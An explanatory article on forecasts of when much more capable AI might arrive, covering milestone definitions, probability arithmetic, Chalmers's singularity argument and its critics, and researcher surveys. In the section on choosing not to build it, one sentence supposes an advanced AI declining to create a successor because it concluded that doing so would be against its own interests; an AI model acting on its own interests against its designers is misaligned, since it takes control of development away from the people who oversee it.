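# When much more capable AI might arrive, and why some argue for studying it now

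## What exactly is being forecast?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some stated level of ability, usually that of skilled people or higher. Forecasters build timelines from surveys of researchers, trends in test scores and projections of computing power, and their answers range from the next few years to the next century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, attributes much of the apparent disagreement to people using the same word for different events. Some disagreement remains even among people who share a definition and look at the same data.

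### The milestones

The best-known target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats skilled people at most cognitive work. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of "most economically valuable work", which leaves open which tasks count and how many of them make "most". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much tighter definition from LEAP, a regular panel of experts and practised forecasters. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks.

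The largest surveys of AI researchers use other terms. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in its own right, such as sitting on a jury. They also asked about the full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents placed the two about seventy years apart, even though the definitions sound nearly the same. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the HLMI label for something weaker, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

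Some forecasters have largely dropped AGI as a target because the term is so loose. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of how AI might automate its own development, for example, uses other milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, which could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI developer. In a mid-2026 update, the group described this as the point where the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) could also take over the rest of AI research, which requires what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

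The milestones beyond the SAR cover cognitive work in general, not just AI research. Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the group treats it as its nearest equivalent to AGI. Superintelligence, which is further out, exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between them and the median professional. If the best person in a field is three standard deviations above the median, superintelligence begins at nine standard deviations above it.

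Definitions of this kind are also used in law and policy. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, they can affect both the agenda and how well a legal framework can be enforced.

### One system against several definitions

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, thought that AGI had probably arrived with it, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that it had. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists.

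Astra easily qualifies as AGI by one definition. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict text) were general even though they were barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, holds that the "G" stands for generality and that AI has had it since it mastered language, which would make AGI several years old.

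Astra fails the HLMI test because "every task" includes physical ones. The survey's own list of tasks includes wiring a new house, which a language model alone cannot do. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work but sets a very high bar for office work. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test built from multi-step professional assignments, and 41.4% on another test, AutomationBench. Neither score translates directly into LEAP's terms, but a system with those results seems unlikely to beat nine in ten professionals at nearly everything they do, in every desk occupation.

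A higher test score would not necessarily show that a system is AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could carry its reasoning over from one request to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions against treating even a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a four-part definition of AGI that includes general robotic skills. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, this makes the definition too strict, since robotics lags behind. But the definition doesn't require carrying out long projects or having new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Huang had earlier used an even looser standard. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) recounts that an AI agent only had to create a briefly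 viral app worth a billion dollars to meet it. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

### Existing, in use, and changing society

A system that meets a given definition may stay in a laboratory for months, and a widely used product may take years to show up in economic statistics. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three events: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; companies build it into widely used products and workflows; and it begins to measurably change productivity, jobs, security or geopolitics.

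A model can exist without being deployed, as two cases from 2026 show. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra formalised and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society described it on 10 September. Staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, were also working with unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

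The delay between deployment and social change can be far longer. American manufacturers began to adopt electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, so the lag may be shorter for AI. Even so, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 can both be right.

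The wording of a question determines which of these events a forecast is about. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". They counted an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to, so a task can count before any system performs it. LEAP's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale. Strictly, the panel forecasts when more than half of its members will agree that AGI exists, so the forecast also includes the time they take to recognize it. Transformative AI, another common target, is defined by its effect on society, which must be at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

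### How to read a probability forecast

A proper timeline gives, for each year t, the probability F(t) that the event has happened by then. F can rise or stay level but cannot fall, and it may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the event might never happen. The median is the year in which F reaches 50%, and the lower and upper quartiles are the years in which it reaches 25% and 75%.

Grace and colleagues asked each survey respondent for only three points on a probability curve, such as the years by which an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that both steps require judgement, so the published median depends partly on the analyst's choices.

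A median also doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The median is five years after the 10% date, but the 90% date is more than fifty years after the median. Reporting this forecast as "coding automated in 2032" leaves out that range.

Many forecasts are also conditional, meaning that they give the chance of one thing on the assumption that another holds. LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come by then, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is the product of the two:

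0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

So the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. The panel's conditional upper quartile is 2065, so this happens somewhere in the later 2050s.

This arithmetic is exact for one person's beliefs but only approximate for a group's medians, because the person with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the other. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and their conditional chances for 2050 are 20%, 50% and 90%, in some order. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. The median of the panelists' own chances for 2050 depends on who gave which answer, even though the published medians stay the same. If the panelists who said 50%, 80% and 95% gave conditional chances of 50%, 20% and 90% respectively,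 their own chances for 2050 are 25%, 16% and about 86%, with a median of 25%. If they instead gave 20%, 90% and 50%, the median is 47.5%.

Other conditions are stated without a probability. For HLMI, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues without major disruption. Since mid-2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts on the assumption that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. To get an unconditional forecast from either, a reader has to estimate how likely the disruption or the slowdown is.

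### Exponential growth and doubling time

Several forecasting methods rest on quantities that grow exponentially, that is, by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The usual way to express the speed is the doubling time, d. If a quantity starts at x₀, then after a time t it is

x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/d)

and, solving for the doubling time,

d = t ÷ log₂(x(t)/x₀)

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis such growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

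A well-known example is the time horizon estimated by the research group METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that METR predicts the system will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or about 7.5 doublings, so the time horizon doubled roughly every 4.7 months. The Opus 4.6 measurement is very noisy, though. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, which implies a doubling time of between 3.5 months (for 66 hours) and 5.6 months (for 5 hours).

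The formula can also produce a date. In the AI Futures Project's simplest calculation, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The calculation assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, so it has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. With Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, that is about 21 months, or spring 2028 if counted from mid-2026. With a doubling time of seven months, it would be about 30 months, or around the end of 2028. All three inputs are largely judgement, and the calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant.

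### Four families of method

Forecasters use four broad kinds of method to arrive at a timeline. Surveys, panels and prediction markets gather people's expectations. Extrapolation from test results extends the trend in what AI systems can do until it reaches a level that seems to match the milestone. Projections of compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, estimate how much a given ability would require and when developers will have that much. Models of AI research automation estimate how much AI systems will speed up the development of their successors, and how much sooner the milestones will then arrive. Forecasters often combine these methods. The AI Futures Project, for instance, has used METR's time horizons to estimate how much compute an Automated Coder would need, and then modelled the effect of automation on the pace of AI development.

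### The starting point in late 2026

"Much more capable" means more capable than systems that already do a good deal of skilled work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was tested on questions about real spreadsheets and reports, and it answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). METR found that models at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers were still in control, and the company did not yet have a SAR. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Meeting the standard for an ordinary job is still harder than passing many tests. In *How good are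 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

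## Is there good reason to think such systems will arrive at all?

The forecast probability that AI much more capable than today's will have arrived can level off below 100%. How far below depends on whether such AI is possible and whether anyone will build it. Some doubters think no machine could ever match human intelligence. Others think today's methods can't produce such a machine, though different methods might, or that it is a very long way off. These last two views move the median arrival date later. On technical grounds, only an argument that AGI is impossible would keep the probability below 100% permanently.

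### The argument for arrival

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, presents the case for arrival as a set of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. The argument develops I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine better than people at designing machines would go on to design even better ones. It uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

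1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each line also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument barely narrows down the dates. In 2010, Chalmers thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

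Two arguments support the claim that there will be AI. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster. The second is that if the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that follow physical laws, then a close enough simulation of those parts would behave as a person does.

Both arguments are stronger evidence that AI is possible than that it will arrive soon. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years across a whole planet to produce intelligence, and may also have required a lot of luck. Any species able to ask the question will find that it evolved intelligence, however rarely that happens. Simulating the brain might require far more detail and computing power than anyone can supply. AI companies instead use machine learning, which Chalmers also listed as a possible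 path, and its results are now stronger evidence for human-level AI than either argument.

Whether AI leads to AI+, meaning AI smarter than any human, depends on how people build the first AI. Having children is a proven way to create human-level intelligence, but there is no obvious way to improve the process until it reaches that higher level. Brain simulation has the same drawback, since a more accurate simulation would not be more intelligent than the brain it copies. Machine learning is what Chalmers calls an extendible method, because developers can keep improving the algorithm and training for longer. It would be a strange coincidence if humans were at the upper limit of intelligence, and machines already surpass them at some narrower abilities, such as chess and Go.

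The step from AI+ to AI++ is the weakest. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each generation of AI designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent. After n generations intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. Now suppose that the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The total is then

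1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21

and intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it began, even though every generation improves on the last.

### Objections in principle

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI in 1972, when researchers mostly tried to write explicit rules for a computer to follow. He argued that human skill doesn't work that way. An experienced driver, for example, responds to the feel of the road and could not turn that knowledge into a complete list of instructions. Chalmers replies that this objection applies to only one kind of program. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system of another kind, such as a network of simple connected units, and engineers can build such systems too.

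Today's language models are networks of that sort and learn their skills from examples. Their success supports Dreyfus's criticism of rule-based AI but undermines any broader claim that computers can't acquire tacit skill. The objection remains most plausible for physical work, where robots still lag well behind.

Another objection comes from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so the mathematician's mind can't be running on those rules. A common reply is that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody could know that about rules complicated enough to describe a human brain.

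Penrose thinks that the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Another reply, from Chalmers, is that these would still be physical processes, so an artificial device might exploit them too. If Penrose is right, human-level AI would then need a new kind of hardware. But by late 2026, AI systems running on ordinary chips had settled famous open problems in mathematics, where the objection ought to be strongest. These results don't strictly refute Penrose, because a proof from accepted axioms doesn't require the special insight he has in mind, but they do suggest that a machine can get a very long way in mathematics without it.

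John Searle and Ned Block raise the separate problem that a machine might behave exactly as a person does and still have no mind. This makes no difference to timelines, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone and forecasters define all their milestones the same way.

The remaining objection is that something non-physical helps produce human behaviour and that no machine could copy it. Chalmers finds little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter settled. As machines learn more tasks, less human behaviour is left that might need a non-physical explanation.

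### The intractability argument

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) raise a newer objection. They accept that the mind is a kind of computation but deny that engineers could find the right program in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions, with error-free data, a guarantee that a suitable program exists, and free use of any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

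Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s, then a behaviour picked at random is human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|. Dr. Ingenia needs a program A, no longer than some limit K, that does slightly better:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the length of a situation's description. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The learning method doesn't have to be reliable, since its probability of finding such a program can be just as small.

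van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia Theorem: no method can do this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. As n grows, the resources needed soon become astronomical. The theorem depends on the usual assumption that a large class of problems, known as NP-hard, has no fast general solution.

The proof works by contradiction and uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. In this problem, someone receives a stream of data and must say whether a short program predicts it perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on the stream several times and test the resulting programs on fresh data. A program that beat chance would show that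 the data were predictable, and repeated failure would show that they weren't. This would solve an intractable problem quickly, so the learning method can't exist.

The paper concludes from this that human-like AI within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely and that today's systems are "decoys". The theorem is too weak to support that conclusion. The proof takes any data from Perfect-vs-Chance and treats them as if they were records of human behaviour. It therefore rules out a method that works on every possible set of data, including data that look like pure noise to any fast method. But human behaviour has structure. Language has grammar, people have recognisable goals, and similar situations tend to call for similar responses. A learning method could exploit this structure and still fail on the hardest cases in Perfect-vs-Chance. To support the paper's conclusion, someone would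 have to prove that learning remains intractable even for data with this structure.

The theorem also covers tasks that machines can learn. Telling cats from dogs in photographs is a case of the same formal problem, where the photographs are the situations and the two possible behaviours are answering "cat" or "dog". Learning programs easily beat chance at this task because real photographs are also far from arbitrary.

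Van Rooij and colleagues defend their conclusion by arguing that current systems seem human-like only in lax tests and are wrong in exponentially many situations. But the number of possible situations also grows exponentially with n, so a system that gives a human-like response 90% of the time is still wrong in exponentially many of them, even though it beats chance by far more than Dr. Ingenia's system needs to.

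Matching human behaviour is also a different goal from AGI as most forecasters define it. LEAP's definition, for example, is based on whether a system outperforms professionals, which it can do without working the way they do or making the same mistakes. The argument is more persuasive against people who call AGI inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that knowing a search will succeed requires a method that provably finds its target in a realistic time, and that no AI company has one.

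### Are today's methods enough?

Many more researchers doubt current methods than claim that such systems are impossible. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students. Academia was the main affiliation for 67% of respondents and corporate research for 19%, and more than half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% those on embodied AI (AI that acts through a body). The 76% is therefore probably a share of those who chose the AGI questions, who may not be typical of the 475, let alone of AI researchers in general.

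The question also doesn't cover dates or other methods. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new approach to produce AGI within five years. In the chapter on embodied AI, members of the expert panel behind the report find no intrinsic obstacle so far to embodied agents that perform at human level or beyond.

Early in 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly said that human-level AI will not come from "just scaling up LLMs", or large language models (Fortune, 2025). This claim and the majority view in the survey are hard to test against the systems of late 2026, because developers have not only scaled up models but also added tools, memory and software that checks a model's work. The rapid progress since early 2025 is evidence against the sceptics if these additions count as part of the current approach. If they count as new ideas, the sceptics may have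 been right that scaling wasn't enough, but the new ideas arrived quickly.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes the latter view. METR had put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's model Mythos at about 16 hours of software work. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent improvement probably came from symbolic tools, such as programs that run code or verify a result by explicit rules, rather than from larger models. Of the researchers who answered the AAAI questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

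GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles partly fit this account, since the same model did far better when it could carry its reasoning over between requests. Whether the improvement comes from the model or the software around it makes no difference to someone who wants to know what AI will be able to do, but it does affect how long the trend will last. Marcus expects these techniques to work best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and less well in areas without such checks.

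Marcus's other main complaint is reliability. A 50% success rate is a low bar, and METR's estimates are lower when the bar is 80%. Marcus also expected Mythos to score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a test of how much online work AI can do. Later models were still unreliable. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer many office questions correctly every time, and no model in Hong's tests met the standard for an employee.

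These are arguments that AGI was not close when Marcus wrote. They leave open whether it will come, and even the reassurance that there is no need to panic is qualified by "(yet?)". Sarma and colleagues likewise treat disagreement over the limits of current approaches as one of the main reasons people's timelines differ.

### Does each improvement lead to the next?

The strongest objections to the later steps of Chalmers's argument come from the philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but disputes the claim that it will then improve itself until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

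The main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Computer chips improved at a steady exponential rate between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and the industry made up the difference with far more people and money. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

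Bottlenecks are another reason. If a fraction p of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of at most

1 ÷ (1 − p)

so speeding up nine-tenths of the work can never make it more than ten times as fast. For AI, the slow part might be building chip factories or generating electricity. Fast growth often ends for reasons like these. Thorstad recalls a famous model from 1960 that extended the growth of the world's population and had it reaching infinity by 2026.

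Chalmers had anticipated the objection about diminishing returns and offered a counterexample. Alan Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet he invented the computer, while the average person invents nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that the example conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been just as intelligent without being able to design a computer.

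The chip industry's history supports both sides. Research became much less productive, but chips kept improving because the amount of research grew faster than its productivity fell. AI that can do research would add researchers, so self-improvement could continue as long as the extra work outpaced the growing difficulty. METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic suggests that this was happening in 2026. But that finding also comes from a single moment, so it can't show that the effect would last through dozens of generations.

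### What is growing?

It is also unclear what it would mean for a system to be many times more intelligent than a human. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent as a result. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and other tasks. Thorstad challenges defenders of the hypothesis to propose a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially.

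METR's time horizon has been doubling every few months, which makes it an obvious candidate for a measure on which AI progress is exponential. But whether growth looks linear or exponential depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Conversely, AI progress would look linear if it were measured by the logarithm of the time horizon.

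Chalmers concedes that a change of scale can make the argument fail, and offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create even better ones. Improving that ability must also improve others, such as the ability to do science. This version is easier to test, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI systems had become much better at programming and mathematics, but had improved less at handling robots or working reliably in an office.

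Even if all of these objections succeed, AI could still become far more capable than it is today. Thorstad grants that falling research productivity may not be a serious obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Both the Automated Coder and AGI in LEAP's sense could arrive even if AI++ never does.

### Choosing not to build it

Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely thing to prevent such systems from arriving. People may lose interest in building more intelligent machines as the prospect comes closer, or governments may forbid it. An AI+ might also decline to create a successor, because its designers made it that way or because it concluded that a successor would be against its interests. When Chalmers discussed these questions at the US military academy at West Point, someone asked whether the American government might step in to prevent AI+. The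 cadets and staff agreed that it wouldn't, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power built AI+ first.

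## What do surveys of AI researchers say about when?

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Taken together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that HLMI, which covers every task, will be feasible by 2042, and the same chance that FAOL, which covers every occupation, will be feasible by 2098.

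These figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. In the previous survey, fourteen months earlier, the dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

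### Six surveys since 2012

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran their survey, which used a weaker definition of HLMI, in 2012 and 2013. They questioned four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. About two-thirds of the AGI group replied but only a tenth of the Greek group did, so the AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers. This probably made the overall result earlier, because the AGI group's median was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most cited authors.

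Grace's first survey, in 2016, used a clearer rule for whom to invite: researchers who had published in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It also used the HLMI wording that AI Impacts has kept since.

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences. They reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Their definition required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is easier to meet than "every task", but the median date was almost the same as in 2016. Respondents may have been reacting to the general idea of human-level AI more than to the exact definition.

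AI Impacts went back to the original wording in 2022, and in 2023 it expanded the survey from two publication venues to six.

| Year of survey | Replies | Response rate | What machines must do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2019 | 524 | 20% | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid person | 2060 |
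| 2022 | 738 | 17% | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Same as 2016 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | Same as 2016 | 2042 |

Some accounts of the 2022 survey give 2059, the date in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts' first report of the results.

### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent. Half of the respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half estimated the probabilities for fixed periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 10, 20 and 50 years for full automation of labor (FAOL).

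An analyst then fits these points with a gamma curve, which starts at zero on the date of the survey and climbs towards 100%. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. The combined result hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that match every answer exactly. But every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so the method can't represent the view that HLMI may never arrive.

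Finally, the analyst averages the curves. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the probabilities that n respondents give for year t, the group's probability is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

Averaging the years instead would not work, because a few people give enormous numbers. In 2023, the mean answer for the time until a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

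The average can hide almost any amount of disagreement. Suppose three researchers give these probabilities for HLMI:

| | By 2030 | By 2060 | By 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Researcher B | 0% | 50% | 98% |
| Researcher C | 0% | 1% | 72% |
| Average | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The group's forecast is 10% by 2030, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2150. Three researchers who each gave those numbers would produce the same forecast, even though in this group A is nearly certain that HLMI will exist by 2060 and C is nearly certain that it won't. The 10% by 2030 comes entirely from A, since the other two rule out HLMI by then. C's doubts are the main reason the group's forecast doesn't reach 90% until 2150.

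Individual researchers gave very different answers. When the 2023 survey asked for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 40 years, roughly one in seven of those asked said 10% or less, and another one in seven said 95% or more. For full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. The narrow band around the average in the published charts is a confidence interval, which measures how precisely the survey estimated the average. It shrank in 2023 because more people took part. A band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

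### The 2023 answers

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the most thoroughly documented of the series, respondents' combined forecast was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The corresponding years in the 2022 survey were 2029 and 2060. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the 2023 forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, compared with a 50% chance by 2164 in the 2022 survey. The 2023 HLMI forecast combines 1,714 answers, and the FAOL forecast combines 774.

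The 10% date for FAOL, 2037, shows how a minority can set one end of the curve. Among respondents asked for the year when FAOL would have a 10% chance, the median answer was 2063, 40 years away. Among those asked for the probability by a given year, the median was 0% for 2033 and 2% for 2043. Most researchers therefore gave FAOL much less than a 10% chance by 2037, but some gave it a far higher chance, which raised the average to 10%.

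The survey also produced an indirect estimate by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Someone who has worked for ten years and thinks the area has covered a third of the distance would, at the same pace, expect to wait another twenty. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL, although it applies to single research areas and ignores any acceleration. Of those surveyed, 60% thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17% in the first half.

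The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. A separate group rated the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. Of this group, 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 47% thought it unlikely, and the rest put the chance at about even.

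### Why two similar questions give dates 69 years apart

In the 2016 survey, the forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 75 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The gap was 104 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Yet a machine that can do every task can presumably do every task that makes up a job, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI, or at most slightly later if a job is more than the sum of its tasks.

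Each person answered only one of the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should hold much the same views on average, and the gap must come almost entirely from the questions themselves. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions besides the definitions.

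One is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People answering about FAOL might be allowing for a war or some other disaster. This can't explain much of the gap, as Adamczewski's reconstruction of the two curves makes clear. The FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, by which time the HLMI curve is already above 50%. If disruption were the only difference, then

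chance of no disruption by 2051 = FAOL ÷ HLMI < 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.40

so respondents would have to see a more than 60% chance that some disaster prevents full automation by 2051. Few people are likely to be that pessimistic about the next three decades.

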